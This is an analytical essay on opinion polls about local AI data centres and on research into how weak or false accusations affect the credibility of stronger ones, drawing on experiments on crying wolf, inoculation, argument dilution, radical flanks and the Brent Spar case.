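Complaints about the conduct of companies and officials are among the best supported. In several states they hid basic facts from the public, and xAI ran turbines without permits. Google's share of the water used in The Dalles is publicly documented. There is good evidence that data centres have raised electricity costs in the PJM region, though not in the country as a whole.

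Most of the exaggerated claims describe a real problem but give the wrong cause or the wrong number. Cooling Meta's computers did not dry up the Morrises' taps, Google did not cause Uruguay's water shortage, and no state's household bills rose 267%.

Several serious accusations remain unresolved: that Meta's builders ruined wells in Georgia, that xAI's turbines have harmed people's health in Memphis, that a larger reservoir in The Dalles would kill fish, and that Tucson households will end up paying for Project Blue. The first two are hard to settle mainly because nobody took measurements before work began. flatts proposes that no company should break ground until residents have learned from an independent study how much water the project will take and what could happen to their wells. Testing the nearest wells first would have cost very little compared with Meta's $750 million data centre,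 and could have shown whether the company was at fault.

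## Do people oppose data centres, or AI and the companies behind it?

Developers and protesters both need to know what the public objects to. If people oppose data centres because they believe wrong numbers about water and power bills, the right numbers should change some minds, and a company that fixes a real fault should benefit. But people who distrust AI and the companies behind it have little reason to believe those companies' numbers, and a better cooling system will win over few of them.

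### How quickly opinion turned

In August 2025 a poll of American voters by Heatmap, a news site about climate and energy, found 44% in favour of a data centre near them and 42% against, according to *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025). By May 2026, Masley writes, Heatmap's figures were 21% in favour and 71% against.

Gallup first asked about local AI data centres in March 2026 and also found 71% opposed, 48% strongly. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, compares this with the 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same survey. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has not gone above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

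Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. By the summer, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were opposed, and adults under 30 were the most opposed age group, at 70%. The newest polls also show opposition rising. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in October that half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of home, up from 28% in January. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, a survey of likely voters in mid-November, found that opposition had grown five points since July.

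Two other polls found more supporters than opponents. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* reports one, designed by researchers at Harvard and MIT. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports the other, by Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI labs. The table gives percentages, and "neither" is what remains after subtracting support and opposition from 100.

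| Poll | Date | Support | Oppose | Neither or unsure | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Aug 2025 | 44 | 42 | 14 | Climate news site |
| Harvard and MIT | Nov 2025 | 40 | 32 | 28 | University researchers |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–Mar 2026 | 21 | 49 | 30 | University research centre |
| Gallup | Mar 2026 | 27 | 71 | 2 | Gallup's own survey series |
| Milltown | May 2026 | 38 | 34 | 28 | Adviser to AI labs |
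| Heatmap | May 2026 | 21 | 71 | 8 | Climate news site |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Jun–Jul 2026 | 14 | 61 | 25 | University research centre |
| Rasmussen Reports | Nov 2026 | 35 | 57 | 8 | Pollster, which pays for its own polls |

The level of opposition depends heavily on which pollster is asking, but Heatmap, Annenberg, Politico and Rasmussen each asked at least twice and all found that it had risen. Rasmussen's increase is only just larger than sampling error would explain.

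### Why two polls in the same month disagreed

In May 2026, Heatmap found opponents ahead by 50 points, while Milltown found supporters ahead by four. Both firms polled registered voters, so the difference must come mainly from how they asked the question or recruited people.

As in polls on AI itself, offering a middle answer changes the results a lot. Gallup and Annenberg were both polling in early March, but the levels of opposition they found were 22 points apart. Gallup offered four answers, from strongly favour to strongly oppose, and only 2% of people didn't choose a side. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and about 30% did. Support differed by only six points, so most of the people who chose the middle answer would probably have told Gallup they were opposed.

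That explains only part of the gap between the Milltown and Heatmap polls. In Milltown's poll, 28% took neither side. Even if all of them had joined the opponents, opposition would have reached 62%, nine points below Heatmap's figure, and support would have stayed at 38%, compared with 21% in Heatmap's poll.

Poll results probably also depend on whether the question mentions AI, as Gallup's did. Echelon Insights' *Friday Findings*, a June poll, found that voters opposed both "digital" and AI data centres, but AI data centres were less popular. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), a think tank's poll from the same week as Milltown's, found that 60% would support data centres that keep email storage free, but support fell when the question linked them to AI.

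Milltown's sample is a less likely explanation. The firm interviewed 6,872 people from online panels and deliberately included extra respondents from Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, where companies are building data centres. Pollsters normally correct for this. Even without a correction, the extra respondents would probably not have made the results more favourable to the industry, because Gallup found opposition highest in the Midwest and South. Rainey also used an online panel of registered voters, but 29% of them viewed data centres favourably and 48% unfavourably. Milltown was the outlier that month, and some of the gap remains unexplained.

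Milltown Partners also has a commercial interest in finding that the public can be persuaded, because persuading the public is its business. *Behind the Backlash* (2026) promises readers "the messages most likely to move public opinion". This is a reason to prefer other polls where they conflict with Milltown's, but it isn't evidence that Milltown rigged anything.

### The case that it is about the buildings

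Masley thinks most opponents of data centres object for the reasons they give. He says commentators tend to attribute the backlash to their own concerns, such as hostility to big tech or fear of dangerous AI. He admits that his explanation is convenient for him too, since he writes about people's mistakes over data centres.

Masley's first piece of evidence is that most opponents don't mention AI when asked for their reasons. In April Gallup asked them to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. Half mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, about a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as utility bills. Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% raised AI itself, depending on how far two of Gallup's categories overlap. An open question is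 a fairly good test because it doesn't suggest answers, although people asked about data centres will naturally focus on the buildings themselves.

Masley also argues that people who wanted to hit back at Amazon could fight its distribution centres, but voters in the Echelon poll overwhelmingly supported having one nearby, while an AI data centre ranked below a nuclear plant. His argument that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are popular companies is weaker. One of his readers noticed that the main favourability poll he used dated from 2021, though Masley says a newer one found similar numbers. People can also like Amazon's deliveries without trusting it with AI, and Pew found that most Americans have little confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

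The best evidence for his view is the Annenberg survey. While opposition to data centres rose 12 points, the share who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed, from 42% in spring to 39% in summer. A steady dislike of AI could still have contributed to the rise if people had only recently connected AI with data centres. But 54% of people who never use AI expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users, and the two groups opposed local data centres almost equally, at 64% and 60%. If dislike of AI were the main cause of the opposition, the two groups should have differed by more than four points on data centres.

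PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment grew over the year, as Masley would expect.

Masley blames the opposition to data centres on years of news coverage of local harms, some of it accurate and some not. The coverage alone can't explain the timing, because Heatmap's respondents were still evenly split after two years of it. He says more people then learned that a company wanted to build near them. The election campaign probably added to the opposition. Politico counted 579 advertisements in close races that mentioned data centres, and nearly all were hostile.

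### The case that it is about something larger

Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data centre near their home. Axios takes this to mean that data centres have become a stand-in for anger about AI. The figure means little without a comparison to supporters, most of whom may not live near a data centre either. Axios also cites a Pew finding that living close to an existing or planned centre has little effect on people's views. The 8% figure does show that opponents rely on what they have read or heard, as Masley also believes.

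Living near data centres doesn't necessarily make people accept them. Zhang and Siddiki write in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that residents of northern Virginia are resisting new data centres after years of living beside existing ones.

The Harvard and MIT survey, which YouGov conducted with 1,000 people, examined which beliefs are associated with support for data centres and opposition to them. Two-thirds of respondents expected a data centre to raise electricity prices, and nearly as many expected it to create long-term jobs. People who thought prices would fall were 36 percentage points more likely to support a centre than those who thought prices would rise. That gap shrank by about half when Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, controlled for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. According to the Salata Institute's *On data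 centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), beliefs about quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other factor. Axios reported that they were twice as important as electricity prices.

Either way, the result is less informative than it looks, because someone who thinks a project will make her town a worse place to live has more or less said that she opposes it. "Quality of life" can also include noise, traffic, pollution or simple dislike, so the finding doesn't separate objections to the building from objections to its owner. The survey was also done in November 2025, before most of the rise.

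*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute that tried to separate opposition to data centres from opposition to AI and the companies behind it. The institute randomly assigned 809 adults to consider one of four facilities within ten miles of their home: a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. People liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data centre and the landfill. They also rated the honesty of the firms behind each facility, and judged data-centre developers the most likely to break promises or hurt a community to get ahead.

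The researchers conclude that people are judging the AI industry. "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers," Maura Austin says in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026). But the results also support the simpler explanation that people are judging the building. Their willingness to accept one depended largely on whether they expected it to benefit their town, and they expected the least from the data centre. It was also the only one of the four buildings that they expected to benefit the state more than the town, and the country more than the state. A third of those asked about a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favourably. Only 15% of those asked about a data centre did so, and a fifth of that group were sceptical. Low expectations are fair, since even Google's large site in The Dalles employs only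 about 200 people. Cole herself suggests that developers seem opportunistic because they bring so little, which would make distrust of them partly a result of the low benefits. The experiment varied the building but not how far people trusted its owner, so it can't show whether the distrust or the low expectations came first.

A June survey by the same institute suggests that opposition to data centres is not mainly opposition to AI. The researchers asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, according to UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. Answers about hypothetical payments are unreliable, and the group included people with no opinion. But someone who believes AI will ruin the country would probably not accept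 a rebate. The institute has its own interest in the question, because it regards data centres as vital to national security.

Others attribute the opposition to how companies behave when they arrive. According to a reader's comment on Masley's blog, Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviewed people about data centres around the Midwest, thinks that making farmers sign non-disclosure agreements significantly worsened the problem. Brian Merchant, who has written a history of the Luddites, argues that these English textile workers, who broke machines in the 1810s, hated the way factory owners imposed technology on them rather than technology itself. He sees the present revolt against tech companies in the same light. Cottom (2026), a sociologist writing in *The New York Times*, thinks the risk of living beside a data centre may bring people to a meeting, but that anger at corruption and corporate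 misconduct keeps them involved.

The secrecy these writers describe is well documented. But interviews can't establish how common the feeling is, and most people who oppose data centres in polls have never dealt with a developer. A little survey evidence does support the writers' view. Rainey told voters that developers had pledged to pay for their own power supply but weren't legally bound to do so. Only 15% thought the pledge sufficient, while 61% wanted Congress to make it law.

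*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* suggests another cause: people dislike building anything. It notes that power lines, which it considers almost harmless, poll nearly as badly as coal plants. But a general dislike of building can't be the whole explanation, because the same public welcomes car factories and warehouses.

Those factories are also a problem for Masley's argument, because steel and car plants use a great deal of water and power, and voters in the Echelon poll wanted them anyway. Water use alone is therefore not enough to turn people against a building. They seem to object to a particular deal, in which the town supplies the land, water and power, most of the benefit goes elsewhere, and the company negotiates in private. On the present evidence, their stated complaints are sincere, and the deal matters more than views of AI in general. Distrust probably matters most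 later, when the company tries to explain that the complaints are wrong.

### Why water?

In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, Alberto Romero gives several reasons why water became AI's best-known environmental fault rather than something else.

Romero argues that everybody is in favour of clean water, so critics can bring it up without starting an argument, whereas those who bring up copyright have to deal with fair use. The complaint about water also needs no expertise, because a gallon is easier to picture than a kilowatt. People tend to think of resources as fixed, too, so any water a data centre uses seems to come from somebody's tap. Romero also treats the complaint as a way for progressives to feel morally superior, and even as a substitute for religion. He concludes that critics are immune to facts because the belief protects their identity.

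The simpler parts of Romero's account are plausible, since concrete claims like "a bottle of water per email" are easier to remember and repeat. But he offers no survey evidence, and the surveys that exist fit his account badly. In Gallup's open question, people mentioned water about as often as energy. In the Virginia institute's survey, "water" and "power" were the most common words in opponents' answers among both Republicans and Democrats, so a theory about progressive status-seeking fails to explain a large share of opponents. His reasons would also explain a true complaint as well as a false one, and the complaint can be true in dry towns or where a data centre needs a huge supply of water on the hottest days.

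Less psychological explanations account for much of the focus on water. A town council can often refuse to supply water, which makes it a natural subject for a public meeting. Campaigners also had ready-made material. Masley, in *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use*, criticises a media group with over two million subscribers for repeatedly suggesting that data centres limit ordinary people's access to water, and notes that activists have quoted its videos at government meetings. Few listeners knew enough to object. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that not many Americans claim to know a lot about data centres.

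### Do the facts change minds?

The most quoted evidence that they do is a single number from the Rainey Center. Its poll of 1,010 registered voters is also the source of a claim that support "swings by a net +31 points" when people learn that data centres recycle water. Rainey compared modern data centres to car washes, told respondents that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years, and then asked whether knowing this changed their view. Thirty-seven per cent said they were now more supportive and 6% said they were less supportive, and Rainey subtracted one from the other to get 31.

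This does not mean support rose by 31 points, because the people counted as more supportive include anyone who went from hating data centres to merely disliking them, and any fan who became keener. Since 29% already had a favourable view, most of the 37% could in principle have been existing supporters. Rainey did not ask the same question before and after the message, and describes no comparison group that went without it.

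People also like to seem open to information, especially when a pollster asks whether it has changed their minds. All eight arguments for data centres that Rainey tested in the poll scored between +24 and +37, including one that family photos would otherwise end up in data centres accessible to the Chinese government. Scores this similar probably reflect politeness as much as persuasion. The water message also presented data centres favourably, because it described closed cooling loops and left out the many centres that evaporate water in cooling towers. Masley first cited the water result as a 31-point jump in support, then withdrew the claim when a reader explained the arithmetic.

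A proper test gives the information to a random half of the sample and compares the two halves. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came closest to this. They gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text on AI and the environment. Some texts described how AI saves energy, and others described how much it uses. The researchers attributed each text to a scientist or a journalist. Respondents then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100.

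Reading a few sentences changed people's beliefs about AI and the environment much more than their support for regulating AI companies. People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. Favourable texts raised the rating by about 21 points and unfavourable ones lowered it by about 29, with little difference between messengers. Support for regulation, measured on a scale of the same length, rose by about five points after the unfavourable texts and fell by about four after the favourable ones, though the fall was too small to rule out chance. The experiment concerned energy, not water or a nearby data centre, and the texts did not correct a mistake that people already held.

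Research on other subjects suggests that such effects can last. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading one opinion article moved people's views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change persisted for at least a month. Views on subjects the article didn't cover barely moved. Coppock and Green (2022) also found in experiments that changing one political attitude often left related ones unchanged. These findings give little support to Romero's claim that people are immune to facts. They also suggest that the right water figure may not win a planning vote, because a resident can accept it and still oppose the project over noise, bills or jobs. Opponents of Project Blue, near Tucson, kept fighting it after its developer switched to air cooling.

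Nobody appears to have published an experiment that would answer the question directly. Researchers would give a random half of the people near a proposed site an accurate account of its water use and its effect on bills, ask everyone the same question about the project, and ask again a month later. If some of the accounts came from the company and others from an independent engineer, the researchers could also measure how much distrust of the company weakens the effect of the information. Accurate information would not always help the builders. Households in the region served by the PJM grid would learn that their bills had not risen 267%, but also that data centres had made them higher.

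## Can weak accusations blunt stronger ones?

Correcting a false claim can change how people respond to the next one. A household that learns its bill did not rise by 267% might become wary of everybody who complains about data centres, or might still associate data centres with high bills. Researchers have studied both reactions in other settings, including tornado warnings, drug advertisements and protest movements, with mixed results.

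### What an accusation is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a firm has done some harm, and a critic then accuses it. How far she should change her mind depends on how readily he accuses firms that have done nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

chance of guilt after an accusation = (*p* × *g*) / (*p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *i*)

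where *p* is the chance she gave beforehand, *g* is the share of guilty firms that the critic accuses and *i* is the share of innocent ones.

A reader might think a firm has a 30% chance of being guilty, based on 100 similar firms of which 30 are guilty. A careful critic who accuses 90% of guilty firms and 10% of innocent ones would accuse 27 of the 30 guilty firms and seven of the 70 innocent ones. Since 27 of the 34 firms he accuses are guilty, his accusation should raise the reader's estimate to 79%. A careless critic who also accuses 90% of guilty firms, but 60% of innocent ones, would accuse the same 27 guilty firms and 42 innocent ones. His accusation should raise her estimate only to 39%.

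The result also depends on where she starts. If earlier accusations had already brought her to 60%, one from the careless critic would take her to 69%. Each of his accusations multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6), so just three would take her from 30% to 59% if each rested on separate evidence. If the second and third merely repeated the first, they would add no new evidence, but a listener who didn't notice the copying would count them anyway.

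| Chance of guilt beforehand | Share of innocent firms the critic accuses | After an accusation | If he says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 30% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 93% | 14% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 27% |

Repeated careless accusations therefore make each new charge less informative while raising general suspicion. Firms also gain less from being innocent. If a listener initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a firm is guilty, hearing from the careful critic moves that estimate to an average of 72% when the firm is guilty and 12% when it is innocent. With the careless critic, the averages are 36% and 27%.

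Real listeners don't know *g* and *i*. They have to guess them from how earlier accusations turned out, which they may never learn. Psychologists also have good evidence that people combine such information in ways that violate Bayes' rule.

### False alarms

Crying wolf means losing credibility by raising alarms that prove false. Most research on it concerns weather warnings, because forecasters record which ones came true.

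In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), 2,000 people in Britain played a ten-round game for money. In each round, players held 500 points, saw a forecast, and said how many points they would pay for protection against an extreme season that would otherwise wipe out all 500. For nine rounds, some players saw accurate forecasts, with 25% of warnings false, while others saw forecasts that warned too often, with about 58% false. In the last round, everyone saw accurate forecasts. After a warning in that round, players who had been warned too often offered 305 points, and the others offered 330.

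That is a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Even the players who had seen many false alarms offered far more after a warning than without one (170 points). A third group, whose forecasts had failed to predict extreme seasons, became more cautious in general, offering 349 points after a warning and 202 without one. People who have been harmed without warning may be readier to believe the next alarm, whoever raises it.

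Advice can be worth following even when most of its warnings are false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a game in which players decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was above one in six. Advice based on that rule produced false alarms 64% of the time. When the researchers raised the rate to 68%, players followed and trusted the advice less, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference, and both very low and very high rates led to worse decisions. Later researchers cite this experiment both for and against the cry-wolf effect.

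Players did better, and followed the advice more, when the forecast gave the probability of frost. Critics can likewise say how sure they are. The comparison is limited, though, because a town that salts its roads needlessly pays for the salt itself, while a false accusation harms someone other than the critic.

Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States and found that the local false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. The average respondent lived in a county where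 nearly nine in ten warnings had been false.

One reason may be that respondents had not noticed how often warnings were false. Their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the true rate, and they overestimated how accurate warnings were. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, although studies of flood warnings have found the opposite. Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, but no statistical model can fully account for the differences between counties, so neither study is conclusive.

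If people fail to notice false alarms about tornadoes, which they can check by looking out of the window, they will surely fail to notice many false accusations against companies. An accusation can stay unresolved for years, and the correction may never reach those who heard it. When a correction does reach them, openness seems to help. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that being open can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source.

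### Weak arguments as a vaccine

A poor accusation could also protect the accused, if listeners get practice in rejecting it. The social psychologist William McGuire called this inoculation in the early 1960s, by analogy with vaccinating people with a weakened virus. He and Demetrios Papageorgis wrote essays attacking beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale, agreement averaged about 12.6 among students who read no attack and 6.6 among those who read one without preparation. Students who had read some objections with answers before the attack averaged 10.3. Reading only arguments for the belief beforehand helped little, with agreement averaging 7.4 after the attack.

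Weak accusations can inoculate people against stronger ones only if someone rebuts them. According to *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, a review of the theory, an inoculating message has two main parts: a threat, which makes people realise that their view is open to attack, and a rebuttal supplied in advance. A weak accusation left unanswered provides only the threat, and not much of one, since an explicit warning tends to work better than merely meeting an opposing argument, as *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* notes. The accused firm usually has the strongest motive to supply the rebuttal.

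In pooled results from several dozen experiments, inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people who had read nothing, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. They resisted new arguments about as well as the ones they had seen refuted. A company that publicly refutes the weakest charge against it might therefore gain some protection from a stronger one. However, the protection weakens after about two weeks, and some attempts fail. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested messages meant to protect people's New Year's resolutions. The messages made people feel that their resolutions were at risk, but left them no more confident, and no more determined to keep their resolutions, than people who got no message.

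Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a dispute among researchers over whether practice in spotting falsehoods, known as inoculation, might make people reject everything. An early re-analysis of eight studies questioned whether inoculation improves people's judgement. A later one, covering 33 studies and more than 37,000 people, found that they got better at telling reliable news from unreliable news and did not become more distrustful in general. People trained in this way should still be able to recognise a strong accusation after rejecting a weak one, though few people get the training.

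Inoculation also protects a view the listener already holds. It could keep a firm's admirers loyal, but a listener who suspects the firm has no good opinion of it to protect. If the firm defends itself with a weak excuse and an opponent refutes it, inoculation may instead protect her suspicion, making her harder to win over with a better defence.

### Too many points in one case

A critic can weaken her own case by adding weak points to strong ones, which psychologists call argument dilution. James Shanteau demonstrated a simple form of it in 1975 with two boxes of beads, one 70% white and the other 70% red. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, and people estimated the chance that it was the mostly white one. After two white beads they put it at 69% on average, though Bayes' rule gives 84%. The next two beads were one white and one red, which cancel out, so the estimate should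 not have changed. It fell to 64%, and then to 61% after another such pair.

In 1981, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley found that people made less extreme predictions about how a person would behave when they were given irrelevant details along with a telling fact. The usual explanation is that people average the evidence when they should add it up. If a listener scores two serious charges at 9 and 8 out of 10, the average is 8.5. Adding two petty charges, scored at 3 and 2, lowers the average to 5.5, even though the firm is now accused of more.

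The closest evidence on accusations comes from drug advertising, where the weak points are minor but relevant. American regulators require advertisements to list a drug's frequent side effects as well as its severe ones, so a listener hears about strokes and dry mouth together. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, played 804 people a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta, either in full or without the three seconds that mentioned three minor side effects. Those who heard the full version judged the side effects 0.17 standard deviations less severe. They also remembered more of the severe side effects than the other group did, so they had not been paying less attention.

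The pair repeated this with printed advertisements for other drugs and found effects of 0.25 to 0.37. The average effect across their studies, which included 2,855 people, was 0.285. The order of the side effects made no difference, but the dilution disappeared when the researchers printed the severe ones in large red type and the minor ones in ordinary black.

These results are fairly consistent, but they come from one team and mostly measure how severe people thought the side effects were. In three experiments, Sivanathan and Kakkar tested directly whether the longer list made the drug more attractive, and it did not. They infer an indirect effect, in which people who saw less danger liked the drug more. A campaigner who adds weak accusations to serious ones may therefore make a firm's record look less serious without making people like the firm more.

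Psychologists also disagree about why dilution happens, which affects when to expect it. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that a detail weakens a judgement when it makes the person being judged seem less typical of a category. A detail that fits the stereotype can strengthen the judgement even if it proves nothing. By that logic, a petty charge that fits a firm's image as greedy might harm the firm more. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to listeners' assumption that people say only what is relevant, which leads them to give weight to whatever they hear. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* disputes the idea that people combine evidence badly, and explains the effect by what they infer when some evidence is missing.

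### Repetition and residue

People also come to believe claims because they have heard them before. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible statements, some true and some false, on three occasions two weeks apart. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new ones hardly changed. Psychologists have reproduced this many times, even with statements that people knew enough to reject. People tend to find a false headline more accurate if they have seen it once before, but repetition doesn't have this effect on a claim as absurd as "the Earth is a perfect square".

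A correction removes much of a false belief but seldom all of it. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 people, found that corrections had large effects of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but the misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations afterward. This remaining effect was larger when people had thought up their own reasons for believing the falsehood, as someone who already dislikes a company might. Warning people in advance reduces it, according to *Vaccination against misinformation*.

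Many of these experiments use invented news stories about fires or robberies, which nobody has a prior reason to doubt. The residue is probably smaller when a well-known company disputes a charge from the start. But it still departs from Bayes' rule, under which a listener who learns that a charge was baseless should go back to 30%. If she stops at 40% instead, the baseless charge has made the firm look worse to her, and she will weigh the next charge starting from 40%.

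Crying wolf can lower a person's opinion of the accuser at the same time as repetition lowers her opinion of the accused. Most experiments measure only one of these opinions, so they would miss a change in the other.

### Extremists and moderates

Movements usually include some people who are more radical than the rest. Their effect on support for the movement's moderates is called the radical flank effect. They might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or discredit the whole movement.

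Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether one group's radical tactics affect support for a more moderate group in the same movement. They ran two experiments with 2,772 Americans. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale after the radical tactics and 5.01 after the peaceful ones. The second experiment used two climate groups, and support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale.

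Both gains come to about 0.14 standard deviations, which is smaller than the crying-wolf effect in the forecasting game. In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by nearly a full point, about four times what the moderates gained. Neither experiment found any change in support for the cause itself. The results were similar for Republicans and Democrats.

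A contrast like this may be easier to produce in a survey than in life, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the effect could shrink or reverse if a movement's opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same. They also found signs of guilt by association, though the moderates gained overall. Other experiments are less consistent. *The Radical Flank* reports one with 485 people, in which moderates gained from the presence of violent activists, and another with 455, in which the main result was that the radicals lost support.

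This research applies only loosely to weak accusations. Radical tactics increased support for the moderates, but a more radical agenda, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, had no reliable effect. Simpson and colleagues also did not vary whether the radicals told the truth. An activist who invents a figure may give people a reason to doubt a moderate's figures, which throwing stones does not.

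### Brent Spar

The best-known case of a campaign group getting a number badly wrong is Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against the sinking of Brent Spar, a floating oil-storage tank in the North Sea. The tank was 137 metres tall and mostly under water. Shell no longer needed it and had the British government's approval to sink it in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it on 30 April. Television stations across Europe showed boats spraying them with water cannon, German drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl complained to the British prime minister. Shell dropped the plan on 20 June.

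Four days before that, Greenpeace had announced that the tank still held 5,500 tonnes of oil. Shell had estimated about 50. In September Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, wrote to Shell to apologise. The activists had sampled a pipe leading to the storage tanks, not the tanks themselves. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian inspection company that Shell had asked to check, later put the amount at roughly 75 to 100 tonnes, so Greenpeace's figure was too high by a factor of more than 50.

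Greenpeace lost credibility with British journalists, some of it before the apology. At the Edinburgh television festival that August, news executives from the BBC and Channel 4 said they had relied too much on the group's footage and had let it shape the story. Newspapers that had covered the occupation sympathetically ran harsh pieces about the apology.

Similar damage is hard to find among the public. In 1998 governments around the north-east Atlantic banned companies from dumping almost any disused steel installation at sea, as Greenpeace had wanted. Surveys in the early 2000s by Edelman, a public relations firm, still placed the group among the most trusted organisations in Europe.

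Being much more accurate than its critics about the oil didn't help Shell much either. It did not revive the plan, and the Spar became the base of a quay in Norway. In November 1995 Nigeria's military government executed Ken Saro-Wiwa, who had campaigned against Shell's pollution of the Niger Delta, and Shell faced another wave of protest. A firm with a bad record tends to attract extra blame in a new crisis, which researchers call the Velcro effect. Shell's managers concluded that they had misread the public and rewrote the company's business principles in 1997.

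Brent Spar is therefore a poor example of crying wolf, though people often cite it as one. But it is also a weak test of the idea, because nobody appears to have polled the same people before and after the apology. The false figure came when the boycott was already under way, so it can't have done much to win the campaign. Greenpeace's main objection was that companies should not use the sea as a dump, and that sinking this tank would set a precedent for hundreds of other structures. Several scientists disputed how much harm sinking it would do, but that argument did not depend on how much oil was on board. A false figure should do more damage to a campaign that depends on it.

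Greenpeace also corrected itself, and people could judge it by its long record. One conspicuous error among many claims should not greatly change a reasonable listener's estimate of how often it accuses the innocent.

### When the audience can tell critics apart

Greenpeace made the false claim in its own name, so anybody who lost trust knew whom to blame, but many accusations reach people without a clear author. Suppose a listener hears an accusation that is equally likely to come from the careful or the careless critic in the earlier example, and she can't tell which. On average the two critics accuse 90% of guilty firms and 35% of innocent ones, so the accusation raises her estimate that the firm is guilty from 30% to 52%. If she knew who was speaking, the careful critic's accusation would raise it to 79% and the careless critic's to only 39%. The careless critic's mistakes therefore make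 the careful critic's accusation 27 points less persuasive, while the careless critic's own accusation gains 13 points from the careful critic's accuracy.

People who say that weak criticism discredits strong criticism usually fear that transfer, which happens only if the audience treats the critics as one group. If listeners judge them separately, a careless critic mostly damages his own reputation and may even make a careful one look better. Dilution likewise occurs when a listener judges a weak point and a strong one together, as she is likely to if one speaker makes both. She has less reason to do so if one point comes from a lawyer and the other from an anonymous post.

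Careful critics can help the public distinguish them from careless ones. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by openly distancing themselves from radicals. This was again about tactics, but rejecting an ally's false number should work at least as well, because it shows that the critic checks even the claims that help her case. Allies may call it disloyal. Accused companies benefit when the public sees all critics as one group, and they encourage this when they answer the most foolish critic as though he spoke for the rest.

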